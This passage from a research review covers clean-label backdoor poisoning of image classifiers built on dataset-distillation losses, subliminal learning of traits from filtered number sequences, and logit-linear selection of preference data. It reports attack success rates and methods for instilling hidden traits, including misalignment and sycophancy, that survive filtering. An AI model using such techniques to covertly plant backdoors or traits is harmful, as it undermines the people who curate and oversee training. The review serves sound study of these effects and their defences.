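The two sides are the weights that result from training on each set. A few altered koalas must stand in for a set of mislabelled cats while still looking like koalas, much as Wang and colleagues' distilled digits had to stand in for 60,000 real ones.

Dao and colleagues could therefore borrow their methods from dataset distillation. Parameter matching uses the trajectory-matching loss of Cazenavette and colleagues, gradient matching follows Zhao and colleagues, and feature matching is based on distribution matching. In each case, the altered photographs replace the synthetic images, and the photographs with the trigger replace the real training set.

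They tested the attacks with real objects photographed in varied settings. The victim started from a pre-trained network and fine-tuned all its layers. The attacker altered 26 to 30 training photographs, less than 0.3% of the total, by at most 16/255. The table shows how often the classifier assigned new photographs containing the object to the target class.

| Training photographs | Sunglasses | Fake beard | Tennis ball | Phone |
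|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real trigger photographs, wrong labels | 99.5% | 100% | 73.0% | 56.4% |
| Turner and colleagues' method | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Parameter matching | 65.8% | 99.8% | 26.9% | 2.2% |
| Gradient matching | 99.1% | 100% | 75.3% | 61.5% |
| Feature matching | 99.3% | 100% | 59.2% | 32.2% |

Gradient matching did about as well as the mislabelled photographs it was meant to replace, and slightly better with the tennis ball and the phone. Accuracy on other images fell by less than two percentage points. The comparison puts Turner and colleagues' method at a disadvantage, because it pastes the same digital picture of the object into every training image, whereas a real tennis ball varies in apparent size, position and lighting between photographs. Each column also covers only one randomly chosen pair of classes.

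These results are good evidence that clean-label poisoning and dataset distillation share their mathematics, since loss functions written to compress datasets can also be used to plant backdoors. But Dao and colleagues found that the unmodified methods worked poorly, so they had to retrain the attacker's network repeatedly on the altered photographs and use several networks at once. Trajectory matching had clearly beaten gradient matching at compressing CIFAR-10, but the backdoor method based on it was the weakest of the three.

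The altered photographs also have a weakness that distilled images have: they depend on the network used to make them. In a test that used the tennis ball and altered 20% of the koala photographs, gradient matching with a ResNet-18 succeeded 81.5% of the time against another ResNet-18, but at most 0.4% of the time against three other designs. When the attacker used all four designs together, the success rate was 87% to 94% on three of them and 37.2% on the fourth, a small vision transformer. Some of the perturbations were also recognisable to people. In the altered photographs of faces, Dao and colleagues could make out the shapes of sunglasses and beards.

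## Language models that pick up a trait from unrelated text

Most of the image sets described so far were made by deliberately optimising pixels, but subliminal learning happens without anyone optimising the training data. A language model told to love cats writes ordinary-looking lists of numbers, and a second copy of the model starts naming cats as its favourite animal after training on those lists. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Other researchers have since reproduced it, but they disagree about how it works.

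### From a prompt to a preference

The original experiment, as van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe and repeat it, has five steps:

1. Give a language model a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, such as "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." This model is the teacher.
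2. Ask the teacher to continue thousands of short lists of random numbers, usually with up to ten more numbers of at most three digits.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Take a fresh copy of the same model, without the prompt about owls, and fine-tune it on the remaining requests and replies. This copy is the student.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal in many different wordings, and count how often it names the teacher's.

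A control student trains on numbers that the model wrote without the prompt about owls. Comparing the two students separates the effect of the teacher's preference from the effect of training on numbers.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, added a stricter filter, using another language model to remove any sequence with a possible link to cats, such as one containing a 9 (for a cat's nine lives) or the character codes that spell "cat". They then trained students on 10,000 sequences. The original model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, named cats in 2.0% of its answers, while the students did so in 67.7% on average. Style can transfer too. A student trained on numbers from a teacher instructed to love haiku answered open questions in haiku.

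The effect varies a lot between traits and models. When van der Weijden and colleagues tested politicians as well as animals, one Qwen student answered "Donald Trump" about 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for the control. But students whose teachers favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. Training also damaged some students. Only about half of the Qwen students' answers about animals were valid one-word answers afterward, compared with 99% before.

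Students may pick up the idea of an animal more than a liking for it. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, also trained students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. These students named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of their answers, almost as often as students of a cat-loving teacher (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). The teacher's attitude did transfer for the colour crimson. Students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite 65% of the time, compared with only 3% for students of a teacher that hated it.

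### Weak signals in the numbers

The teacher's prompt must change the numbers somehow, or the student would have nothing to learn from, but the change is small. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell sequences from a teacher prompted to love pandas apart from control sequences, and it did hardly better than guessing.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure the change with a preference gap. For a request p and a reply r, the gap is

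G = log P(r | trait prompt, p) − log P(r | neutral prompt, p)

where the second term is an average over several neutral prompts. A positive gap means that the reply is more likely from a model with the trait prompt. Single replies can have a negative gap, but Liu and colleagues prove that the average over the teacher's own replies is never negative, and that it is above zero whenever the prompt changes the distribution of replies.

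The gap can be tiny. If a model picks each of two numbers half the time, and the trait prompt raises the probability of the first to 55%, the average gap per choice is only about 0.005. Nobody could detect gaps this small in one sequence, but they add up over thousands of sequences, like the weak but constant pushes on a weight described in the background section.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in training. When they trained a model for one step on a single sequence, the correlation between the sequence's gap and the change in the model was only 0.05 to 0.27. They then sorted the sequences into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average gap and its student's total movement towards the trait was 0.77 to 0.85. Each of these correlations is based on only ten students, and the movement was measured in log-probabilities.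 The effect on the students' actual answers was clear in Qwen but weaker in Meta's Llama.

In 2025, Amir Zur and colleagues proposed token entanglement as an explanation of which numbers pass on a trait. A token is a word or part of a word, and a model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than activations in its last layer, so it cannot adjust every token's probability separately. As Amjith and colleagues explain, raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087", and a prompt containing "087" can make a model favour owls. On this account, a teacher that favours owls writes "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns to do the same also becomes more likely to name owls.

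Entanglement cannot be the whole explanation. Blank and colleagues report that the preference still transferred after Simon Schrodi and colleagues removed the entangled tokens from the training data. Schrodi's group attributes the transfer to divergence tokens, the rare positions in a sequence where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. When they left these positions out of the student's training loss, most of the transfer disappeared. This is good evidence about where the signal is, but Blank and colleagues object that it does not explain how learning to predict a few digits differently makes a model prefer an animal.

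### A direction added to the activations

Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector. A language model passes a long list of activations from layer to layer for each token, and a steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to those activations to shift the model's behaviour. They define one vector for the teacher and one for the student:

v_teacher = E[h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

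v_student = E[h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

Here x is a request for numbers, h stands for the original model's activations, h_student for the student's, and E is the average over many requests. The teacher vector is the average change the trait prompt makes in the original model's activations, and the student vector is the average change fine-tuning makes. If fine-tuning reproduces the prompt's effect, the two vectors should point in similar directions. Their cosine similarity rose steadily during training for every trait tested, but stayed near 0.1 for control students.

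Blank and colleagues tested whether these vectors cause the transfer by adding each one where it is normally absent and removing it where it is normally present.

| | Vector added | Vector removed |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher vector, while the teacher writes numbers | Students acquire the trait although the teacher had no trait prompt | Students acquire almost none of the trait although the teacher had the prompt |
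| Student vector, while a model answers questions | The original model shows the trait without any training | The student loses more than half of its trait-related behaviour |

The vectors are therefore largely sufficient and largely necessary, but they do not explain the whole effect. In Qwen, adding the student vector did not reproduce the full preference for cats. The teacher vector also captures only part of the prompt's effect on the numbers. The original model predicts the cat-loving teacher's numbers better with the prompt than without it, and adding the vector at one position gave about 32% of that improvement. Blank and colleagues also chose the layers and vector strength separately for different tests, which makes a positive result easier to get.

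The vector helps predict which traits will transfer. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how often the original Qwen named the animal when they added its teacher vector, and how often a trained student named it. The correlation between the two rates was 0.752. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector had no effect on the original model's answers and the preference did not transfer. The peacock vector worked well, but students had not acquired the preference after two passes through the data, though they had after ten.

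Blank and colleagues also steered teachers with random vectors. Students trained on the resulting numbers learned these vectors too, although the vectors had no recognisable meaning. This suggests how text can transfer an unrelated trait. Adding a cat vector to a model makes it talk about cats, and also shifts the probabilities of numbers in ways specific to that model. Filtering removes the talk about cats but leaves the shifted numbers. A student with the same weights can fit those numbers by learning the same vector, which makes it talk about cats too. A different model would usually represent cats and numbers differently.

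In their experiments, this worked only with an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which is standard for language models. Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its gradients, so weights with small gradients also move. Blank and colleagues found that a small share of the trainable weights had very large gradients, which overwhelmed the weak push towards the teacher vector under plain gradient descent. The trait transferred with plain gradient descent when they froze the tenth of the weights with the largest gradients and multiplied the steps of the rest by the same factor.

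### Adapter size and the amount of data

Blank and colleagues found no transfer when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights. Their successful students used LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds a small trainable correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are narrow matrices, the rank r is their shared inner dimension, and α sets the size of the correction. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA of rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

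Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect rose and then fell as they increased the LoRA rank. When the teacher model preferred cats, its student models named cats in 10.7% of their answers at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8 and 1.4% at rank 128, compared with 9.5% for the original model. The rank at which the effect was strongest differed between animals, and full fine-tuning did not transfer the preference. The researchers concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA.

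Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) later showed, in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, that the rise at low ranks came from the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a larger one, so their low-rank students had hardly changed during training. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as the rank increased. Students trained on 25,800 sequences named cats in 87% of their answers at rank 1 and in 3% after full fine-tuning.

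Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly once Feng and colleagues used 500,000 different sequences. Repeating sequences did not make up for having fewer different ones, as high-rank students trained 40 times on the same 10,000 sequences acquired less of the preference than those trained twice on 25,800. Penalising large weights had an effect similar to lowering the rank, and brought rank-256 students to about the level of unpenalised rank-8 students, or above it.

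A low rank, a penalty on large weights and more varied data all make it harder for a model to memorise its training examples. Feng and colleagues hypothesise that these constraints therefore favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simple way to fit its numbers. An ordinary training run may produce less transfer than they found, because for each rank they reported the learning rate that gave the most. But questions with one-word answers can miss some transfer. Many of their student models gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal but mentioned the teacher's animal when answering everyday questions.

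In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), AI agents found that at ranks 128 and 256, restricting LoRA to the first half of the layers transferred all five traits tested more strongly than applying it to every layer.

The amount of data may also explain the disagreement about optimisers. Nief and colleagues found that plain gradient descent worked about as well as Adam, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this. Feng and colleagues compared students of rank 8 over the same number of training steps. With 10,000 sequences repeated 30 times, Adam transferred the preference and plain gradient descent did not. With 100,000 different sequences, plain gradient descent transferred it too, although it needed a much larger learning rate. An adaptive optimiser makes transfer easier but is not necessary.

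### Matching prompts

Nief and colleagues also found that transfer depends on the text surrounding the numbers, and Feng and colleagues' correction does not affect this main finding. Qwen has a default system prompt that gives its name and maker. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned each student of a wolf-loving teacher with one of three system prompts: the default, one that said the model was ChatGPT, or an empty one. They then tested each student with all three. The table shows how often students of rank 32 named wolves. The original model did so 8.9% of the time.

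| Prompt during fine-tuning | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

Students fine-tuned with the Qwen prompt named wolves 12.9% of the time when tested with an empty prompt, but this may not reflect any transfer. The rate was almost the same for students fine-tuned with the ChatGPT prompt, so it is probably close to how often the model names wolves whenever the prompt is empty.

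Students do not always pick up a trait when the prompts match. When the ChatGPT prompt was used throughout, students of the cat-loving teacher named cats at most 1.3% of the time. Students can also show a trait without an exact match. At rank 32, students of an owl-loving teacher, fine-tuned with the Qwen prompt, named owls 16.1% of the time when tested with that prompt and 51.8% of the time when the same words were at the start of the user's message instead.

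Nief and colleagues then switched the LoRA correction on and off at individual tokens. Applying it only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt reproduced most of the effect, while applying it at every other token produced very little. When the system prompt was empty, the effect depended on the formatting markers that appear in every conversation. The student seems to learn to produce the trait when its input contains text that was present throughout its training.

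This is consistent with the steering-vector account. At ranks below 64, keeping only the single strongest direction of the LoRA correction preserved most of the effect. Nief and colleagues suggest that the early layers respond to the word "Qwen" by adding vectors that contain the trait. On that reading, the student has learned something like a steering vector that a particular piece of text switches on.

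### Evidence against a single vector

Hadley and Gultepe (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. Using Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they gave teachers a preference with either a system prompt or a steering vector. Both methods transferred the preference to students. In students of steered teachers, fine-tuning had added something close to the teacher's vector, with a sharp peak at the layer where the teacher had received it. Students of prompted teachers showed no such peak.

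The two papers compare students against different vectors, which may explain much of this disagreement. Hadley and Gultepe took the model's activations when it was asked to talk about an animal and subtracted its average activations across 55 animals. Blank and colleagues measured how the trait prompt changes the model's activations as it prepares to write numbers. A student could imitate that change without resembling Hadley and Gultepe's vector.

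Hadley and Gultepe's second test is harder to reconcile with Blank and colleagues' account. They froze all the model's weights and trained only a steering vector on the teacher's numbers. This transferred the preference even better than LoRA did when the numbers came from steered teachers, but it failed when they came from prompted teachers. They conclude that a prompt changes activations throughout the model in ways that one vector may not be able to imitate. However, they trained the vector at a single layer, whereas Blank and colleagues added the student vector at every layer in their main Qwen test, and the two studies used different models.

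Amjith and colleagues found evidence for a constant vector in students of prompted teachers, using a version of Qwen that also processes images. After training only on numbers, the students' representations of unrelated photographs moved slightly closer to those of photographs of the teacher's favourite thing. Adding a student's average change in representation on text to every token in the original model produced the same shift, more than twice as large.

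More complex abilities may need more than one fixed vector. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher model to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer unrelated instructions. Training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. The best steering vector they trained directly on the counting task reached 48.8%. When the correct count was higher than any in the teacher's training data, the student answered correctly 11.1% of the time, while the steered model never did.

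They also fine-tuned a teacher to answer in French when a request contained a woman's name. Students trained on its number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of requests with women's names and on none with men's names. Those students had learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, which are much like the soft labels used with images. Learning the same behaviour from the written numbers alone took 50 times as many sequences and worked less well. Dubiński and colleagues conclude that steering vectors may explain some subliminal learning but not all of it. Their comparison covers only vectors added at one layer and one token, so vectors added at more layers or tokens might do better.

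Hadley and Gultepe agree with Blank and colleagues that the link between an animal and the numbers need not be meaningful. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights before using it as both teacher and student. If the transfer relied on learned associations, such as cats having nine lives, the noise should have weakened it. Instead, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. They treat this as evidence that accidental connections matter, but they don't claim these are the only cause, because they tried only one kind of noise and generally tested eight animals.

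### Agreement and dispute about subliminal learning

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared the token-level and activation-level explanations on the same students. They measured how training on one teacher's numbers changed the probability of each of 30 related traits. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For instance, training on numbers from a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald".

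They then tested which measurements of the original model predicted this pattern. Across twelve settings, two measures based on entangled tokens correlated with the actual transfer at between −0.13 and 0.44. Adding the activation change caused by the teacher's prompt and recording its effect on the answers gave correlations between 0.35 and 0.81. Comparing how two trait prompts shift the probabilities of all the numbers also predicted transfer fairly well, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.72. So the numbers contain information about which traits are related, but that information seems to be spread over more numbers than just the entangled tokens. These are correlations, and they leave much of the transfer unexplained.

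It is well established that a student model can acquire a trait from filtered numbers generated by a copy of the same model, and that the result depends heavily on the trait, the model and the training settings. Neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimiser is necessary for this transfer. There is good evidence that a direction in the activations plays a large part in it when the trait is a simple preference and comes from a system prompt.

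Researchers still disagree about whether one vector is enough, especially for conditional behaviour and skills. They also cannot yet explain why the effect barely appears in some models, or why results for the same model conflict. Nief and colleagues found almost no transfer in Llama 3.1 8B with 10,000 sequences, while in Hadley and Gultepe's experiments, students trained on 30,000 sequences from prompted teachers named the target animal almost every time. The larger dataset may explain the difference, but the two groups also used different training settings.

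## Which findings from images hold for fine-tuning language models

Language models differ from the image classifiers in earlier sections in two relevant ways. They have already learned a great deal before fine-tuning starts, and text cannot change by tiny amounts as pixels can. The table shows whether each main finding from images holds for language models, and the rest of the section gives the evidence.

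| Finding from images | Condition | Verdict for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden features can teach networks of any design | Other networks must be able to use the features | Holds for some ordinary text, but rarely for number sequences |
| Distilled images work best from the starting weights they were made for | The student must start from those weights | Holds for number sequences, which work mainly within one base model |
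| Many weak signals add up to a strong one | Most of them must lean the same way | Holds |
| A few optimised examples can replace a large dataset | The examples must be able to change gradually | Holds in part, because readable text is hard to optimise |
| A student can learn a whole task from hidden signals | The data or labels must contain enough information | Shown in a few cases, but most students shift a tendency they already have |

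### Dependence on the starting weights

Networks of five designs learned from Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled images, all starting from new random weights. Through subliminal learning, number sequences from one language model can pass its preferences on to another, but usually not to one that started from different weights. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) note in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* that researchers have shown reliable transfer only between models with the same initialisation, which for fine-tuning means the same pre-trained weights.

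Blank and colleagues looked for the reason in two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. They computed a steering vector in each model for ten traits, four of them animals and six emotions. They then had both models write text with each trait, and measured whether adding its own vector helped a model predict that text. The measure was

(ℓ₀ − ℓᵥ) / ℓ₀

where ℓ₀ is the average loss per token without the vector and ℓᵥ the loss with it. The vectors reliably helped a model predict its own text. But adding OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. When Blank and colleagues repeated the test with two models from the OLMo family, the vectors helped in every combination.

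A model with two activations shows how the same numbers can pass a trait to one student and not to another. Suppose its score for "owl" is the first activation, its score for the number 7 is the sum of the two, and its score for the number 4 is the first minus the second. A prompt about owls raises the first activation by 1, which raises all three scores by 1, so the teacher writes 7 and 4 more often. A student with the same weights as the teacher, trained on these numbers, learns to raise the scores of both. Moving the activations in the direction (1, 1) raises the score for 7 fastest, and (1, −1) does the same for 4. These add up to (2, 0), which raises the first activation and therefore the score for "owl".

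Another model might compute the scores of both numbers from its second activation alone. Both directions are then (0, 1), and they add up to (0, 2). This student also learns to write 7 and 4 more often, but its score for "owl" stays the same.

Images distilled for one known set of starting weights are therefore a closer precedent than the relabelled images. Wang and colleagues' most effective images were of this kind, and in the two-weight model, an example that worked from one set of starting weights did nothing from another. Number sequences seem to be similar. They reflect how a prompt shifted one model, and a student can reproduce that shift only if its own weights connect numbers and animals in the same way.

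The two cases share the condition, but their mechanisms are less similar. Wang and colleagues optimised every pixel so that a network could learn from the images in a few gradient steps. Nobody optimises the number sequences, and students can train on them for thousands of steps. A network trained on distilled images learns to recognise real digits, whereas a student trained on the number sequences learns only about its teacher.

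That last difference helps explain why Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations taught new networks almost nothing, although they too were specific to one model. His attack avoided every pattern that separately trained networks respond to. The students started from new random weights and had none of the target network's quirks, so they could learn only from the visible objects. A student in a subliminal learning experiment starts with the teacher's quirks.

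Nakkiran also tested his students on real photographs. A quirk of one network contains no information about what frogs look like, so even a student that had learned the quirk would have failed this test. But a signal that describes only the teacher is enough to pass on the teacher's preference for owls. Nakkiran's experiments did not include a closer vision equivalent of the owl experiment, which would start the student from the weights the target network had before its own training, then check whether the student copied the target's mistakes.

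In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) report that traits can pass between models with different base models when the teacher answers requests on a wide range of subjects. They also cite work by Andrew Draganov and colleagues (2026) showing that poisoned training text can keep its effect after filtering.

### Weak signals that add up

Tsipras and colleagues showed that thousands of features, each barely better than guessing, can together classify images almost perfectly. By the same reasoning, an ordinary text dataset could give a model a trait that none of its examples mention, as long as enough of them slightly favour it. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data: A General Mechanism via Log-Linearity* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a method, logit-linear selection, which picks such examples out of existing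 data. Syla and Li's notes from a lecture on this work give the derivation.

It begins with a huge imaginary table. There is a row for every possible system prompt s and a column for every possible pair of user prompt p and response r. Each cell contains the log-probability that the model gives the response. The main assumption is that the table has low rank. This means that a list of d numbers, φ(s), can describe each row, another list of d numbers, ψ(p, r), can describe each column, and multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the products gives roughly the number in the cell:

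log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

Syla and Li cite measurements by Noah Golowich and colleagues, who found that about 10,000 dimensions captured much of the structure of such tables in a range of language models. The structure was absent in untrained models and developed during pre-training.

If ∅ stands for an empty system prompt, the effect of a prompt such as "You really love owls" is the direction

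v = φ(s) − φ(∅)

Subtracting the log-probabilities without the prompt from those with it gives

log P(r | p, s) − log P(r | p) ≈ v · ψ(p, r)

An example leans towards the trait if this number is positive. Anyone who can run the model can calculate the left-hand side, so they can find the examples that lean towards owls without knowing v or ψ.

Fine-tuning raises the total log-probability of the training responses with no system prompt. Syla and Li assume that it hardly changes ψ and mainly moves φ(∅), the model's default position. For the fine-tuned model M′, the total is then

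Σ log P(rᵢ | pᵢ) ≈ φ_M′(∅) · Σ ψ(pᵢ, rᵢ)

This increases when φ(∅) moves in the direction of the sum of all the examples. If that sum has a positive inner product with v, the model moves towards the position that the owl prompt would have given it and starts to behave as if it had the prompt. Subliminal learning is a special case, because the numbers written by a teacher with the prompt have a positive inner product with v on average.

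The method works best with preference data, in which each prompt p comes with a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. Researchers usually train on such pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the two responses, compared with the gap in the original model. Logit-linear selection scores each pair by how much the system prompt widens that gap:

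Δ = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

Suppose the model gives the two responses log-probabilities of −40 and −42 without the owl prompt, and −41 and −43.5 with it. The gap grows from 2 to 2.5, so the score is 0.5. Neither response has to mention an owl. Under the low-rank assumption, Δ is approximately v · [ψ(p, r⁺) − ψ(p, r⁻)]. The method trains only on the pairs with the highest scores.

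Selection matters because positive and negative scores mostly cancel in a random sample. If the scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the scores of 10,000 random pairs will typically add up to about 100 in one direction or the other. The top-scoring 10,000 of 100,000 pairs would average about 1.75, for a total of about 17,500.

Aden-Ali and colleagues say the method may be less effective on ordinary fine-tuning examples, which have only one response each. Such datasets are less varied, covering fewer directions than pairs of responses do, and their examples all push the model towards some other behaviour as well.

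Shetty, who co-wrote the paper, states its theorem informally in the lecture slides *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (2026). The theorem assumes that the student starts close to the model that scored the data and is trained on the selected pairs until the DPO loss is nearly as low as possible. The changes in the student's preferences then correlate with those the system prompt would have caused, and the correlation does not shrink towards zero. This guarantees the direction of the change, but not that a user would notice it.

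Aden-Ali and colleagues used Tulu 2.5, a standard preference dataset for training helpful assistants. They scored the pairs with OLMo2-7B-Instruct and kept the top tenth. They removed every example that mentioned the target animal, and used only English examples when the prompt told the model to answer in another language. The fine-tuned models then answered ten general-knowledge prompts, 100 times each, with no system prompt. In an answer about personal budgeting, one model compared unexpected bills to an "elephant in the bushes". A model trained on pairs selected with a prompt asking for Spanish answered in Spanish, although its training data contained none. Models trained on pairs selected with a prompt describing a power-hungry ruler gave more answers that another language model judged misaligned.

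The effects also appeared in models from different families than the model that scored the data. Hu and colleagues confirmed this independently. They used a small model, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, to select 25,000 of 740,000 Tulu pairs for sycophancy or for misalignment, and trained five models on each selection. Four of the five models were unrelated to the selector, and most were at least seven times its size. Training on the selected pairs increased the chosen trait more than training on random pairs did.

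Syla and Li explain the transfer by assuming that different models have roughly the same ψ, so an example that leans towards a trait in one model also does in another. As it stands, this assumption wrongly predicts that number sequences also transfer traits between models. Blank and colleagues' account may resolve this, because filtered numbers mostly keep effects specific to one model, whereas selected preference pairs are ordinary prose. Removing every mention of owls from them still leaves subtler connections of meaning, such as tone or subject matter, that most models represent alike.

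If that is right, then in text, as in images, other models learn from a hidden signal only if it consists of patterns that they also use.

Logit-linear selection also resembles Geiping and colleagues' gradient-matching attack, but it selects texts that already push the model in the intended direction, without altering them. It needs only log-probabilities, not gradients.

### Optimised and sampled data

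Most of the image sets owe their effect to gradient descent on pixels. This method works because a pixel's brightness can be changed slightly, and the experimenter can calculate how the change will affect training. As Pakdamansavoji, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training*, a gradient step on a token has no direct meaning because tokens are discrete. Trying every possible text is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens.

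Researchers distilling text datasets have found several ways around this, and *TAKE* (2026) describes each generation of methods as trading one limitation for another. The oldest is to optimise embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model first looks up for each token. Embeddings can change gradually, but the result is unreadable and works only for a model with the same embeddings. For example, Pakdamansavoji and colleagues point out that embeddings made with BERT cannot train RoBERTa, a closely related model. Images are less restrictive, because any network can at least take the same pixels as input.

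Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?*, show how well embeddings can work within one model. For each of six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, they took up to 200 passages of web text and changed the embeddings so that one training step on them would lower the loss on real text as much as possible. Converting the changed embeddings to the nearest tokens gives a jumble of word fragments in several scripts. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-8B after LoRA fine-tuning on 200 passages.

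| Training input | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 91.9% |
| Random embeddings | 71.8% | 87.9% |
| Real text | 77.0% | 93.9% |
| Optimised embeddings | 78.1% | 93.8% |

The optimised embeddings did about as well as the real text, but only half of each training example was unreadable, because the model still had to predict the tokens of the original web passages. Distilled images may likewise look like noise, but their labels are ordinary class names. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether their embeddings would help any other model.

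Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching*, produce readable text instead. They use gradient matching but require every example to consist of real tokens in a plausible order. Their algorithm alternates between adjusting the embeddings to match the gradients and replacing each embedding with the closest of the model's 200 most probable tokens at that position.

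On SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, training on readable text made from optimised embeddings raised the Phi model's accuracy from 69.6% to 90.0%. Replacing each embedding with the closest token in the whole vocabulary instead produced unrelated words, and accuracy was 80.8%. The closest token can be some distance from the optimised embedding, much as rounding every pixel to one of a few colours would spoil a distilled image. Readability therefore improved the training data here, whereas distilled images often work well without being recognisable.

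The advantage of optimised text is largest for very small sets. With five examples, Nguyen and colleagues got 87.0% accuracy on SST-2 using optimised text, 76.6% using the best selection of real reviews and 53.6% using random ones. With 100 examples, the figures were 90.0%, 89.6% and 89.7% respectively. All these figures are slightly inflated, because the researchers reported the checkpoint that did best on the test data.

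Readable text made with one model can also train others. Llama-3.2-1B reached 89.4% accuracy when trained on twenty synthetic reviews made with Phi, compared with 88.4% on random real reviews. OPT-1.3B did better on the random reviews, with 88.7% compared with 87.0% on the synthetic ones.

Pakdamansavoji and colleagues have since removed the need for human labels. Their method sorts texts into groups, for example by clustering, and finds the words to which a model gives a higher probability in one group than in the data as a whole. The group's soft label consists of the model's average probabilities for those words. Across five classification datasets, with as few as five synthetic examples, this gave accuracy 10 percentage points higher than the best method of selecting real texts. The labels therefore mix information about the data with information about the model.

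Text dataset distillation is still a small field compared with image dataset distillation. *Technical Report on Text Dataset Distillation* (Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues, December 2025) found that most work dealt with classification and that no method used a model of more than 1.5 billion parameters to produce the data. *Transferable text data distillation by trajectory matching* (2025) reports that the earlier methods it reviews could not handle tasks that require a model to write text.

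Subliminal learning avoids the problem because it doesn't involve searching for good tokens. The teacher samples tokens as usual, and the signal lies in how often each one occurs. It uses more data, though. Students usually train on thousands of sequences, while ten distilled images were enough to train a digit classifier with known starting weights.

UniDetox, a method for removing toxic language, combines the two approaches. It samples text from GPT-2 XL, favouring words to which the original model assigns a higher probability than a copy trained on toxic text does. Fine-tuning on this text made models from the OPT, Falcon and LLaMA-2 families less toxic as well. Like logit-linear selection, UniDetox compares the log-probabilities of two versions of a model, but it uses the difference to generate new text rather than select existing text. Its developers describe it as an implicit form of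 gradient matching. Sampled text can therefore have an effect like that of optimised data, even on unrelated models, without requiring gradients for individual tokens.

### New skills and existing tendencies

Networks trained on relabelled images started with random weights and learned to classify photographs. A language model that learns to name owls could already talk about them, and fine-tuning only makes it do so more often. Syla and Li describe subliminal effects in general as drawing out a model's existing tendencies, not giving it new information.

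Blank and colleagues' results on animals mostly support this, since a preference transferred only if the teacher's vector already worked on the original model. They also steered teachers towards styles such as a pirate's or Shakespeare's. The vectors for baby talk and young people's slang had little effect on the teacher, which used the style in fewer than 20% of its answers. Students learned the vector in every case, but how much they adopted a style depended on how well the vector worked on the teacher. Fine-tuning can therefore install a meaningless direction, as it did with the random vectors, but a visible trait seems to need something in the model for the direction to act on.

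A model's existing tendencies also affect how its traits change when there is no biased teacher. Yanagisawa and colleagues measured the probability that a model's answer begins with a given animal, averaged over 50 questions. When they fine-tuned models on neutral data, the animals that started with higher probabilities varied more during training. Some traits that failed to transfer, or became less likely, were ones the model favoured at the start. A change in a popular answer is therefore weak evidence of a hidden signal unless it is compared with a control student.

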